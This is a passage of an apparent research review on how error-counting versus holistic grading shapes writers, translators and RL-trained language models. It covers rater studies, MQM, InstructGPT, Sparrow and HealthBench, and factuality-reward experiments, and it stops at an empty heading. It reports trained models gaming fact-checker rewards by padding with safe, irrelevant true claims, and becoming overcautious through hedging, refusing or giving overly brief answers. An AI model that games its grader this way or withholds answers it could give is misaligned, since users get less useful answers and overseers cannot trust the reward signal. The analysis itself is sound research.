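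Gardiner concludes that raters form an impression early and seldom revise it. Errors in an opening might also lower scores more because they obscure what the essay is about, which would be a sensible reason to mark it down. In a second experiment, raters recorded their judgements on a computer as they read, and weak passages again generally lowered scores more when they came early. In a third experiment, however, raters who marked portfolios of several essays averaged the quality of the parts quite accurately. Dividing the material into separate pieces may therefore protect a grader from first impressions.

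When graders mark traits separately, their opinion of one quality can affect their marks for the others, which is called the halo effect. The six TOEFL traits correlated with one another at between 0.66 and 0.89, but most of this apparent halo came from longer essays doing better on everything. For most of the essays, one group marked development and organization and another marked vocabulary, grammar and mechanics, yet development and vocabulary still correlated at 0.85 and 0.82 on the two topics. With length held constant, these correlations dropped to 0.35 and 0.25. Longer essays did better partly because the instructions told the trait raters to give the lowest mark to essays of less than about 90 words.

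A true halo would make a rater who is more generous than another about an essay's grammar also more generous about its sentence variety. The variances that Lee and colleagues report imply a correlation of about 0.4 between raters' disagreements on these two traits. For development and organization, which another group of raters marked together, the correlation was close to zero. These were trained raters, and *Where Student Teachers Struggle* notes that novices are more prone to the effect. Even so, a rubric with six separate scores may contain much less than six scores' worth of information, and all six may reward length.

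### Whether correction makes students write less

If a grader deducts for errors, a writer can raise the score by attempting less. Researchers in second-language teaching have hypothesized that students similarly attempt less when teachers correct their grammar. In *The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes*, Truscott (1996) argued that teachers should stop correcting grammar because it doesn't improve accuracy and does harm. Almost every later article on the subject cites him, according to Mohebbi's *25 years on, the written error correction debate continues*.

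One harm Truscott had in mind was avoidance. *Focused direct corrective feedback* (Valizadeh and Soltanpour, 2021) summarizes his 2007 explanation that a correction makes learners aware of a mistake without giving them command of the correct form, so they hide the weakness by avoiding the corrected structure. Truscott admitted that the strength of this effect was hard to judge.

Researchers look for avoidance by measuring fluency, usually the amount a student writes in a fixed time, and syntactic complexity, for example the number of clauses per sentence. A fall in either could mean students have become timid.

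The clearest result on fluency comes from Semke's (1984) ten-week study of students of German, which Truscott describes. One group received only comments on content, a second received only corrections, and a third received both. Teachers pointed out the fourth group's errors and left the students to correct them. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The students who received only comments on content were significantly more fluent than all the others, and those who had to correct their own errors were the least fluent.

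The students in the fourth group also rewrote every assignment, which may have left them less time for new writing. But rewriting can't explain why students who got both comments and corrections were less fluent than those who got comments alone, so correction does seem to have reduced how much they wrote. A measure of fluency cannot show whether they were avoiding risky structures or merely felt discouraged.

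Sheppard (1992) studied the complexity of writing by two groups of college students. One group received coded corrections and discussed their errors with the teacher, and the other received feedback and discussion on content only. By the end, the corrected students used significantly fewer subordinate clauses relative to the rest of their writing, while the other group did not change significantly. Sheppard thought the corrected students had simplified their writing because they feared making mistakes. But the two groups did not differ significantly from each other, which is the comparison needed to show an effect of correction. A decline in one group and no clear change in the other can easily arise by chance when the true difference is small. Valizadeh (2022), in *The Effect of Comprehensive Written Corrective Feedback*, adds that nobody checked whether a second person would have coded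 the essays the same way.

Truscott also cites Kepner (1991), who compared correction with comments on content in Spanish courses. After 12 weeks the two groups were equally accurate, but students who received comments on content expressed more of what Kepner called higher-level propositions. This is weaker evidence that correction suppresses ideas, because the comments may have taught students to develop theirs.

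Most later studies did not find that correction made students avoid complex language. Van Beuningen, de Jong and Kuiken (2012) studied multilingual teenagers who wrote about biology topics, and measured the share of subordinate clauses and the variety of words. Valizadeh reports that neither giving the correct forms nor only pointing out the errors made the students' writing simpler. Fazilatfar and colleagues (2014) even found that the sentences and vocabulary of advanced Iranian learners became more complex after comprehensive correction.

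Valizadeh's own study divided 90 Turkish university students into three groups, each of which wrote one essay a week for five weeks. One group received the correct form for every grammatical error, another received explanations of the rules, and the third received comments on content, organization and spelling but not grammar. In the tests that followed, students who had received the correct forms wrote more clauses per sentence than the group without grammar feedback. Students who had received explanations did not differ from that group.

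In an earlier three-week study by Valizadeh and Soltanpour, half of 60 Iranian beginners received corrections and revised their paragraphs, while the other half wrote extra paragraphs instead. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of five measures of complexity. However, the teacher corrected only verb forms, word order and subject-verb agreement. Every English paragraph requires these, so students had little opportunity to avoid what the teacher had corrected.

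Both experiments also set a minimum length, and the students wrote little more than that, 250 to 270 words in the Turkish study and about 100 in the Iranian one. Neither experiment could therefore have detected the reduction in quantity that Semke reported. The groups were also small, and a study with 30 students in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations and will often miss smaller ones.

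A more intensive method may have improved accuracy at the expense of fluency and complexity. Hartshorn and colleagues (2010) had 28 students write a short paragraph almost every day for 15 weeks and revise it until no errors remained. These students became significantly more accurate than 19 students taught without this method. They also wrote slightly fewer words in the time allowed, and slightly shorter units of sentence structure, than they had at the start. These declines could reflect mild avoidance, but they were small enough to be due to chance. A similar study over 30 weeks found no difference between corrected and uncorrected students in fluency or syntactic complexity.

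*Dynamic Written Corrective Feedback among Graduate Students* (Eckstein, Sims and Rohm, 2020) varied only when students received corrections. All 23 students wrote two ten-minute paragraphs a week. Twelve received corrections within two class meetings, while the others waited until the last two weeks of the semester. Prompt correction led to more fluent and more complex writing, although neither group became significantly more accurate. This suggests that seeing their errors marked didn't make students timid, since the students corrected all semester would then have written less than those who had seen hardly any corrections.

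### Corrections, penalties and writing for the test

These studies mostly varied the feedback teachers wrote and did not test what happens when each error lowers a grade. Showing a student the correct form of a difficult construction gives them a better chance of getting it right next time, while only deducting a point gives them a reason to leave it out. Valizadeh's finding that direct correction raised complexity therefore doesn't show that deducting points would do the same.

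Of these studies, Robb, Ross and Shortreed's (1986) study of Japanese first-year students comes closest to testing a bare score. Teachers fully corrected one group's errors, marked a second group's with a code, and highlighted a third group's. For the fourth group, they wrote only the number of errors in the margin of each line. All four groups rewrote their compositions in response from April to January. The writing became more complex in every group, and the groups did not differ significantly.

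After nine months of error counts, the students' sentences were no simpler than before. Since every group received some form of error feedback, the study can't show whether students without it would have improved more. An error count in the margin is also less threatening than a lower grade, and the students had to revise their faulty sentences instead of moving on to safer ones.

Students lose points for wrong answers in multiple-choice exams with negative marking, so cautious students with partial knowledge may leave blank some questions they would gain by answering. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compares negative marking with a method that lets students cross out the options they believe are wrong and gives credit for partial knowledge.

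Students left fewer questions blank under the elimination method. In an examination where men and women had left different numbers of questions blank under negative marking, the gap narrowed significantly. Average grades did not rise. The drop in blanks suggests that some students had been withholding partial knowledge, not just declining to guess at random. But students may have been just as cautious as before, because the elimination method let them use what they knew without the risk of committing to a full answer.

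Grading can also change what students practise long before the examination. Several critics whom Gardiner cites, among them Mabry (1999) and Hillocks (2002), object that timed essay tests lead teachers to drill pupils in short, one-draft essays and give less attention to wider instruction in planning and revising. Such tests typically use holistic marks, so holistic grading does not by itself prevent teaching to the test.

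Britton, Martin and Rosen had made a similar complaint about objective tests in 1966. They called an examination's influence on teaching its "backwash", and wanted examinations that would encourage pupils to write regularly. Neither complaint shows that the scoring rule itself was responsible, because a half-hour limit and a predictable kind of question could produce formulaic essays however they were marked. Testing the rule would require giving comparable classes the same tasks and time, varying only how teachers mark the essays, and measuring how similar the essays become.

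### What carries over to a trained model

The findings about graders apply most directly when people supply the reward, or when a model judge was trained on people's marks. Length, however, is weaker evidence of ability in a policy than in a student. In a half-hour examination, a long essay shows that the candidate could produce a lot of text in the time, which weak candidates cannot easily do. A policy can easily generate another 200 words, so training on marks that favour length could make its essays longer without improving its ability. Model judges also have their own bias towards length.

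A grader who reacts strongly to early mistakes would also reward a careful opening more than a careful ending. Among answers with the same number of errors, those with clean openings would score higher on average, so training would reinforce whatever habits produce clean openings.

Student behaviour is a less reliable guide to how training will change a policy. Students get tired and discouraged, and they may spend time rewriting an old essay that they could have spent on a new one. If this is why Semke's corrected students wrote less, the result doesn't carry over to a policy, which changes only because some answers in a group scored higher than others.

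Sheppard's explanation has a closer counterpart in reinforcement learning, one that doesn't require fear. Complex sentences offer more chances for error. If a grader deducts for each grammatical error and gives nothing for complexity, answers in simple sentences will tend to score higher, and training will make them more likely, even if the model can't identify the constructions it gets wrong. Training could discourage difficult claims and unfamiliar forms of argument in the same way.

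For the same reason, the studies that found no avoidance offer only limited reassurance about deductions in training. Their students wanted to learn the language, often had to write a minimum number of words, and received at most a few months of feedback. A policy may go through many thousands of graded answers with no comparable reason to practise what it does badly. An advantage for safe answers that is too small to detect in a class of 30 could add up over that many updates. The basic method also doesn't supply the correct form, the only kind of feedback that raised complexity in Valizadeh's study.

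Exam nerves, on the other hand, should not carry over to models. Training for average reward weighs a lost point the same as a gained one, so a policy that can tell its strong guesses from its weak ones should learn to answer whenever doing so raises its expected reward.

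## What human raters of translations and chatbot answers are told to do

In the British study of around 1934, no essay received both kinds of mark. Machine translation allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers have graded some translations both by overall score and by counting errors. These translations come from WMT, a yearly conference with a competition in which people judge many systems' translations of the same source texts.

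In 2017 the competition's official method became direct assessment, in which a rater scores each translation from 0 to 100. The main form of error counting is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from two European research projects. An MQM rater highlights each error and records its type and severity. A formula, rather than the rater, then produces the overall score from these records.

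### One sentence under MQM

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set the weights that later work also uses. Their raters, all professional translators, marked up to five errors in each segment of one or more sentences. A major error, which could confuse or mislead the reader, adds 5 points. A minor error adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it concerns only punctuation, and a segment too garbled to mark gets 25. The final score is the average of the raters' totals, and zero is perfect. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error. They chose 5 because it distinguished the translation systems well and kept their ranking stable, not because they had estimated how much more a major error harms a reader than a minor one.

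The German sentence "Der Hund ist rausgerannt" means "The dog ran outside". Suppose a system translates it as "The dog walked outside" and drops the full stop. One rater marks a minor mistranslation (1 point) and a minor punctuation error (0.1 points), for a total of 1.1. If two other raters mark only the verb, the segment's score is the average, (1.1 + 1 + 1)/3, or 1.03. "The dog stayed inside" would be a major error and score 5.

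A translation that leaves out the dog could also lose 5 points, because MQM treats an omission as an accuracy error. Otherwise, a system could avoid deductions by leaving text out. Suppose a system translates a difficult phrase correctly with probability p, and a mistake would be a major error. Attempting the phrase loses 5(1 − p) points on average. If omitting it is also a major error, attempting it is better whenever p is above zero. If the rater considers the omission minor, omitting the phrase loses only 1 point, and attempting it is better only when p is above 80%. The same threshold applies to choosing an exact word over a vague one that the rater would mark as a minor error.

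In practice, raters judged 61% of omissions and 72% of mistranslations to be major in translations from Chinese into English, but only 13% and 27% in translations from English into German. If all the rest were minor, translations into English lost an average of 3.5 points per omission and 3.9 per mistranslation, and translations into German lost 1.5 and 2.1. With those average deductions, a phrase would be worth attempting with only an 11% chance of success when translating into English, or 26% into German. These percentages are rough, since translators may mostly leave out phrases that matter less.

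MQM also discourages padding, because adding something that isn't in the source text is also an error. Human translators lost more points than the machines for additions in both language pairs, and for omissions when translating from Chinese. Freitag and colleagues suggest that people sometimes sacrifice accuracy for fluency, so some of these deductions may punish choices that a reader would welcome. Raters can count omissions and additions because the source text determines what belongs in a translation, but a question to a chatbot comes with no such text.

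### How the two methods ranked the same systems

Freitag and colleagues graded ten sets of translations in each language pair, including some by people. MQM ranked the three human translations into German first, second and third, whereas direct assessment in the competition had ranked them first, fourth and tenth. Direct assessment had also ranked a human translation from Chinese last of nine, but MQM ranked it above every machine translation.

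Linguists produced the translation in tenth place by paraphrasing existing translations as much as they could, changing words and sentence structures. It is the closest thing in this study to a writer taking risks with form. Under MQM it lost 1.41 points per segment, compared with 2.02 for the best machine translation, but the two ordinary human translations lost only 0.75 and 0.91. Freitag and colleagues think that having to highlight an error stops raters from penalizing a translation merely because it isn't literal.

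But the raters also differed. Crowd workers did the direct assessment of translations from Chinese, judging each one against a reference translation in English. A mix of researchers and translators did the direct assessment for German. When professional translators gave only an overall mark from 0 to 6, their ranking of the systems was almost exactly the same as the MQM ranking, with the paraphrase third. Crowd workers using the same scale put it fifth. Expertise therefore seems to explain much of what one might otherwise attribute to error counting.

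The same problem affected an earlier claim that machines had matched human translators. The claim was based on direct assessment by bilingual crowd workers, who rated a system's translations and a professional's about equally. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) questions the choice of raters and the practice of showing them sentences without the surrounding text, which hides some errors.

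Even among professionals, the two methods agreed much less about single segments than about whole systems. The rank correlation for segments was about 0.5, so, ties aside, the methods ordered roughly three in four pairs of segments the same way. This disagreement matters more for reinforcement learning than the agreement about systems, because training compares individual answers.

### Marking errors before giving an overall score

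Error span annotation combines the two methods. Raters mark each error as major or minor, without naming its type, and then give the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. If something is missing, they mark a special tag at the end of the translation. The rater tutorial from *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) includes the sentence about the dog. The table compares the tutorial's recommended scores with the MQM weights.

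| Translation | Error marked | Points lost by counting | Recommended overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog ran outside | None | 0 | 100 |
| The dog walked outside | One minor | 1 | 80 |
| The dog stayed inside | One major | 5 | 20 |
| A version without the word "dog" | One major | 5 | 5 |

Counting errors gives the last two translations the same score, but the overall score is lower for the one that leaves out the dog. Another sentence in the tutorial has no wrong words but reads unnaturally. The tutorial tells raters to mark no errors in it and to score it about 70, lower than "The dog walked outside", which has a minor error. A grader who counted only marked errors would give the unnatural sentence a perfect score.

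Kocmi and colleagues tested the method on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human. They compared it with an earlier MQM exercise and also repeated MQM with new raters. The new method and the repeat of MQM each ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as the earlier exercise. The new method's overall scores matched the earlier results better than scores calculated from the same raters' error marks. A typical rater took 34 seconds per paragraph with the new method and 49 with MQM. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that WMT used the method with professional translators in 2024.

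The weights that best reproduced the overall scores were 1 for a minor error and 4.8 for a major one, close to the MQM weights. However, the number of major errors correlated at only −0.52 with the overall score, so raters were also responding to other things. Sometimes they reacted to an error without recording it. When the researchers replaced part of a translation with random words, raters using error span annotation marked the damage in 56% of cases but gave the damaged version a worse score in 86%. The MQM raters marked it in 76% of cases and gave a worse score in 78%.

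An error count also depends on how carefully the rater looks for errors. The original MQM raters marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the raters who repeated the exercise marked 0.53. If training rewards were based on the more lenient group's counts, far more answers would tie at zero errors.

Scores from two groups using error span annotation had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for two groups using MQM. The MQM groups also differed from each other in software and order of presentation. When raters repeated their work after two months, the correlation between their old and new scores was 0.40 with error span annotation and 0.19 with MQM, although a measure based only on rank order favoured MQM.

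### Ranking whole answers for InstructGPT

Chatbot developers have mostly asked for overall judgements. For its 2022 model InstructGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors also scored each answer from one to seven and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts, but the reward model learned to predict their preferences from the rankings.

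While collecting training data, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A helpful answer with a mistake in it therefore had a better chance of winning in training than in the final evaluation.

The published instructions for the final evaluation tell raters to usually prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. But raters should choose an answer that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject is high-stakes, such as medicine or law. A small mistake therefore counts less against a useful answer about gardening than against one about drug doses. The instructions set no fixed penalty for leaving out something needed, but omissions count against an answer when they make it less helpful. The instructions also discourage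 elaboration by listing the avoidance of "overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful.

They also discourage some qualifications. If a user asks why a politician went to prison when she never did, the answer should correct the premise rather than call the matter unclear. But elsewhere the researchers told raters to reward epistemic humility, which they suspect is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. For example, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result.

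### Separate verdicts on Sparrow's rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had raters judge preferences and rule violations separately for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. In one task, raters chose the best of several replies. In another, they tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. The researchers used these judgements to train two kinds of reward model, one for preferences and one for rules. Sparrow's reward was the preference score plus the average score on the rules, minus a small penalty for length and a large one for bad formatting.

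A refusal satisfies most of the 23 rules, since it contains no threats, insults or financial advice. It would lose points on the rule that Sparrow must clearly address the user's queries, and raters would probably not choose it as the best reply. A longer reply incurs a larger length penalty and has more chances to break a rule. The rule on medicine requires Sparrow to suggest a doctor and offer no medical advice, so a reply that only sent the patient with ten days of sedatives back to a psychiatrist would satisfy it.

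Training on preferences alone made Sparrow's replies more popular but increased rule violations. Many of the raters who chose between replies had never done the rule task, and Glaese and colleagues think these raters may have unknowingly picked replies that broke rules. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, and raters still clearly preferred the trained model to the original one.

### Points for each criterion in HealthBench

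According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench over 11 months. Each criterion on their lists is worth between −10 and +10 points. The scoring formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is the sum of points divided by the total positive points available, with a floor at zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the same formula without the floor.

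Suppose a list awards 8 points for naming the right drug, 7 for a precaution and 5 for explaining when to seek urgent care, and deducts 5 for naming a wrong drug. An answer with the precaution, the urgent-care advice and a wrong drug scores (7 + 5 − 5)/20, or 35%. It would score 60% without any drug and 100% with the right one. Naming a drug raises the expected score if the drug has more than a 5/13 (38%) chance of being right. An answer that meets only negative criteria scores below zero, which is worse than the zero given to a blank answer. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which has a model write similar lists, sets a minimum score of zero, so the two answers score the same.

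Most HealthBench criteria reward inclusion. Of the 41,180 that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied to Google's AI-generated search summaries, 70% described content to show and 30% described content to avoid. By weight, Mahmoud and colleagues classify 76.1% as presence criteria and 22.5% as absence criteria. A false claim that no specific criterion covers can lower the score only through a broad criterion about accuracy. Negative criteria can apparently penalize omissions too. One example in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) deducts four points under "completeness" in connection with a recommended monitoring tool.

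According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), HealthBench's accuracy criteria include signalling uncertainty when the evidence is unclear, so qualifying a claim can earn points. A brief mention can be enough to meet other criteria. A grading prompt in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) doesn't require an answer to include every example that follows "such as" in a criterion. One sentence suggesting a healthcare provider satisfies a criterion in *Health-SCORE*, which also has a criterion against long or redundant answers. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, adjusts scores for length.

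The points are also reliable only if the criteria are correct. *Position* (2026) compared the 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines. It found support for 881, but 28 contradicted the guidelines. A model could lose points on those 28 for giving the advice in the guidelines.

Other medical scoring guides from 2026 penalize errors differently. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) scores treatment advice from 0 to 2. A missing or unsafe plan scores 0, and a generic or incomplete one scores 1. A model with no safe plan to offer therefore loses no points by guessing. If it can offer a generic plan, attempting a full one raises its expected score only when it has more than a 50% chance of earning 2 instead of 0.

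*WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, penalizes unsafe answers more heavily than formatting faults. It gives 6 points for passing its main safety criterion and deducts 5 for failing it, but deducts only 1 for a formatting fault. The rubric has 23 criteria, yet the medical experts who answered the questions wrote only 94 words on average, or about four per criterion. Models typically write 200 to 500 words.

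### How often the chatbot raters agree

The table compares agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The Sparrow figures are published values of Krippendorff's alpha. The other two are estimates from published percentages, ignoring ties for InstructGPT.

| Judgement | Agreement | Agreement above chance |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: which of two answers is better | 73% | 0.45 |
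| Sparrow: which of three replies is best | 67% | 0.44 |
| Sparrow: whether a reply breaks any specific harm rule | not given | 0.53 |
| Sparrow: whether a reply is harmful in general | not given | 0.37 |
| HealthBench: whether an answer meets a criterion | 77.5% | 0.36 |

Only the two Sparrow figures on harm come from the same conversations, and there raters agreed more when they applied the specific rules than when they answered the general question. But specific criteria don't guarantee better agreement. In HealthBench, physicians decided that answers met the criteria 77% of the time, so two physicians guessing at that rate would agree by chance in about 65% of cases.

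*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts. Physicians disagreed least about hedging (19.2% of cases) and most about whether an answer sought enough context (30.0%). Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the strictest raters would change little. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and most of the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the user's question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect.

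Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed about borderline ones. This is a problem for training because a policy's answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality. If a single physician decides whether each answer meets a criterion, a difference in reward between two answers may reflect which physician graded each one.

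## How penalties for false statements change what a model says

Reinforcement learning requires grades for many thousands of answers, more than physicians or translators could supply, so researchers who want to penalize false statements have a program look up evidence and grade the answers. Their experiments test the prediction that counting errors makes a model overly cautious. Some of the trained models did leave things out or decline to answer. Others padded their answers with safe, true statements that nobody had asked for.

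### Rewarding the share of true claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, to answer questions that call for several paragraphs of facts. Their judge is a version of VeriScore, a fact-checking program. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, the program searches Google for evidence about each one, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. The original program takes about two minutes per answer. Their version runs the steps in parallel and takes less than five seconds, which is fast enough for training.

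Before reinforcement learning, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen examples. They had the model write ten answers to each question, then trained it on the one with the highest precision. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Accurate answers tend to be short because they leave out doubtful statements, so choosing the most accurate answers also favored shorter ones.

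Reinforcement learning then started from this fine-tuned model. The reward combined up to three of the terms given earlier: F/(T + 1) (listed as precision in the table), the detail bonus with weight λ, and the judge's bonus, which is meant to reward relevance. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, which was not used in training, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

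| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

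Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that training on precision alone leads to short answers, but in this run supported claims rose to 30.0 per answer, while unsupported claims fell by more than half. GPT-4o still preferred the original model's answers more often than not. The researchers suspect that some of the added facts were less relevant to the question.

An extreme example comes from one of their early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes is, the model wrote that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A fact-checker would find this answer detailed and accurate, but a reader who wanted to know about Wildes would learn only his profession.

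The extra 1 in the denominator of F/(T + 1) helps explain why the answers didn't shrink. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that this term favours longer answers when precision is equal. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores only 0.5, while an answer with five scores 0.83 and one with fifty scores 0.98. The run on "precision alone" therefore still penalized very short answers.

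This score also favours easy claims, as precision does. An answer with 40 claims, 30 of them true, scores 0.732. Adding a general claim that is 99% likely to be true raises the expected score to 0.738, while adding a specific claim that is 60% likely lowers it to 0.729. The model therefore scores higher by writing about immigration law than by guessing about Wildes. A bonus for detail makes this worse because it rewards every supported claim, whether or not the claim answers the question. In the table, the small detail bonus produced the most precise answers and the lowest win rate.

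Rewarding relevance fixed much of the problem. The win rate rose from 43.5% to 54.4%, while precision fell by only 1.6 points and answers had one fewer supported claim each. The judge in training was only the original eight-billion-parameter model, so even a weak judge of overall quality can discourage padding that a fact-checker accepts. With the larger detail bonus, however, the win rate fell below 50% again.

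A reward without the extra 1 produced behavior closer to the predicted timidity. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Baidu trained the model Qwen2.5-14B. A small model estimated how likely each claim was to be true, and the reward was the average of these estimates, so an answer with a single safe claim could receive nearly full marks. On one set of questions, precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, while recall (the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at one) fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. On two other sets, recall rose slightly, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers in only 36.8% and 15.3% of comparisons. The reward also penalized excessive length, which may account for some of the lost detail.

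Li and colleagues then combined the truth estimate with a checklist of facts that the original model had stated correctly in earlier samples. On the set where recall had fallen, recall was now 68.1%, slightly above the original level, and precision was 55.2%. The checklist alone kept recall high but slightly lowered precision. Combining the two avoided the loss of detail but gave up more than half of the precision gained with the truth estimate alone.

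### Giving nothing to an answer with any error

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the all-or-nothing rule, which gives zero reward to any response that contradicts web documents. They compared the resulting model with models trained on two other rewards: the share of claims that VeriScore rated as supported, apparently without a relevance bonus, and an overall score from 0 to 10 given by a language model. All figures in the table are percentages except the two in the last rows, which are benchmark scores.

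| Measure | Original model | All-or-nothing | Share of true claims | Overall mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in biographies | 76.2 | 45.8 | 51.7 | 80.4 |
| False claims in long answers, two sets averaged | 61.9 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 65.4 |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6 | 27.6 | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| Best-guess accuracy on PopQA | 20.2 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Best-guess accuracy on GPQA | 48.2 | 48.8 | 47.7 | 52.2 |
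| Quality of chat answers (AlpacaEval) | 54.7 | 53.9 | 42.2 | 55.0 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 62.2 | 59.6 | 60.6 |

Training with the overall mark barely changed chat quality and made long answers slightly less accurate. Both factual rewards cut false claims substantially. The all-or-nothing rule cut them most and left the general scores nearly unchanged, while rewarding the share of true claims lowered chat quality much more.

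In the biographies, the model removed most of its false claims and kept nearly all of the correct ones, which is hard to call timidity. The number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so false claims fell from about 21 to 5.

On short questions, the model could reply "I don't know". After training, it did so on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it still attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all PopQA questions, while right answers fell, by calculation, from about 20.4% to 18.0%. Of the answers that "I don't know" replaced, roughly one in twenty had been right on PopQA and about one in six on GPQA. The GPQA share is below the 25% expected from blind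 guessing among four options.

Best-guess accuracy, the score when the model has to answer, did not fall on either set, so the model had not lost knowledge. On PopQA, the model answered 20.6% of questions correctly when forced to answer but only 18.0% when it could decline. That gap is timidity as defined at the start, but it is small compared with the errors avoided.

### Why the harshest rule did the least damage

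The all-or-nothing rule never rewards adding a claim, so it gives a model no incentive to pad its answers. Suppose six of an answer's ten claims are true. Adding ten safe, true claims raises its precision from 60% to 80%, but under the all-or-nothing rule it still scores zero until the model corrects or removes the four false claims. In the examples that Chen, Asai and colleagues examined, the model trained on the all-or-nothing rule kept its specific advice, although one might expect that rule to cause worse omissions than precision does. The model trained on precision wrote vaguer, more general text.

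The all-or-nothing judge was also more lenient because it penalized only contradictions, not obscure true details that the documents didn't mention. VeriScore counts such details as unsupported, which encourages well-documented generalities. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested the effect of this leniency by rewarding a model for the share of its claims that no document contradicted. The model still drifted towards correct but less relevant statements, so leniency alone doesn't explain the result. Using only two scores doesn't explain it on its own either, because chat quality also fell when the VeriScore share was converted to a one or a zero with a cutoff at 50%.

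An empty answer would still have earned the point, so training needed another safeguard against empty answers. The KL penalty was one such safeguard. Answers kept their detail when its coefficient was 0.003, but not when it was 0.001. However, the main run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001, and only the run on the smaller Qwen3-4B used 0.003.

Early stopping may have protected the larger model. The researchers ended training if a saved version of the model scored more than 10% worse on any general benchmark, so the good general scores are partly a result of choosing when to stop. The model trained on the share of true claims lost 23% on AlpacaEval, well past that limit, so the rule doesn't seem to have protected it in the same way. On Qwen3-4B, the contrast was much smaller. The all-or-nothing model gained 1.3 points on AlpacaEval, and the model trained on the share of true claims lost 3.3.

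In an experiment without a KL penalty, training reduced the number of correct claims per answer in most cases. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, giving a long answer one point only if evidence supported every claim in it. On general factual questions in the main runs, the average number of correct claims, calculated as claims per answer times accuracy, fell from 20.3 to 14.3 for Qwen3-4B and from 19.7 to 14.5 for MiMo-7B. On biographies, it rose for Qwen3-4B and fell for MiMo-7B, and the models refused about 30% and 20% of the questions, respectively.

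The clearest sign of omission came from questions about a document included in the prompt. Correct claims per answer fell from 7.1 to 3.9 for Qwen3-4B and from 12.1 to 5.1 for MiMo-7B. Since the document supplied the facts, lack of knowledge can't explain the drop. Some of the lost claims may have been unnecessary, but Wang and colleagues describe a strategy of avoiding errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers.

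Their reward discouraged brevity only weakly. The judge deducted up to 0.2 for an answer with no extra detail, while a single unsupported claim lowered the score by a whole point. Suppose a bare answer is 90% likely to be free of errors. Adding enough detail to avoid the deduction raises the expected score only if there is more than a 78% chance that all the added claims are true. Three claims that are each 90% likely to be true are all true only 73% of the time, so the model scores higher on average without them.

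Wang and colleagues tried two stronger remedies. The first rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but the judge kept preferring shorter, more accurate answers, and the number of claims hardly rose. The second rewarded the number of claims, which increased but left accuracy lower than in any other version. Replacing the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims slightly improved accuracy per claim. These results don't support a general advantage for the harsher all-or-nothing rule, and they fit the view that much of Chen, Asai and colleagues' success came from the KL penalty and from stopping training in time. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, including how they treated claims without evidence, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either safeguard.

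### A reproduction with much smaller gains

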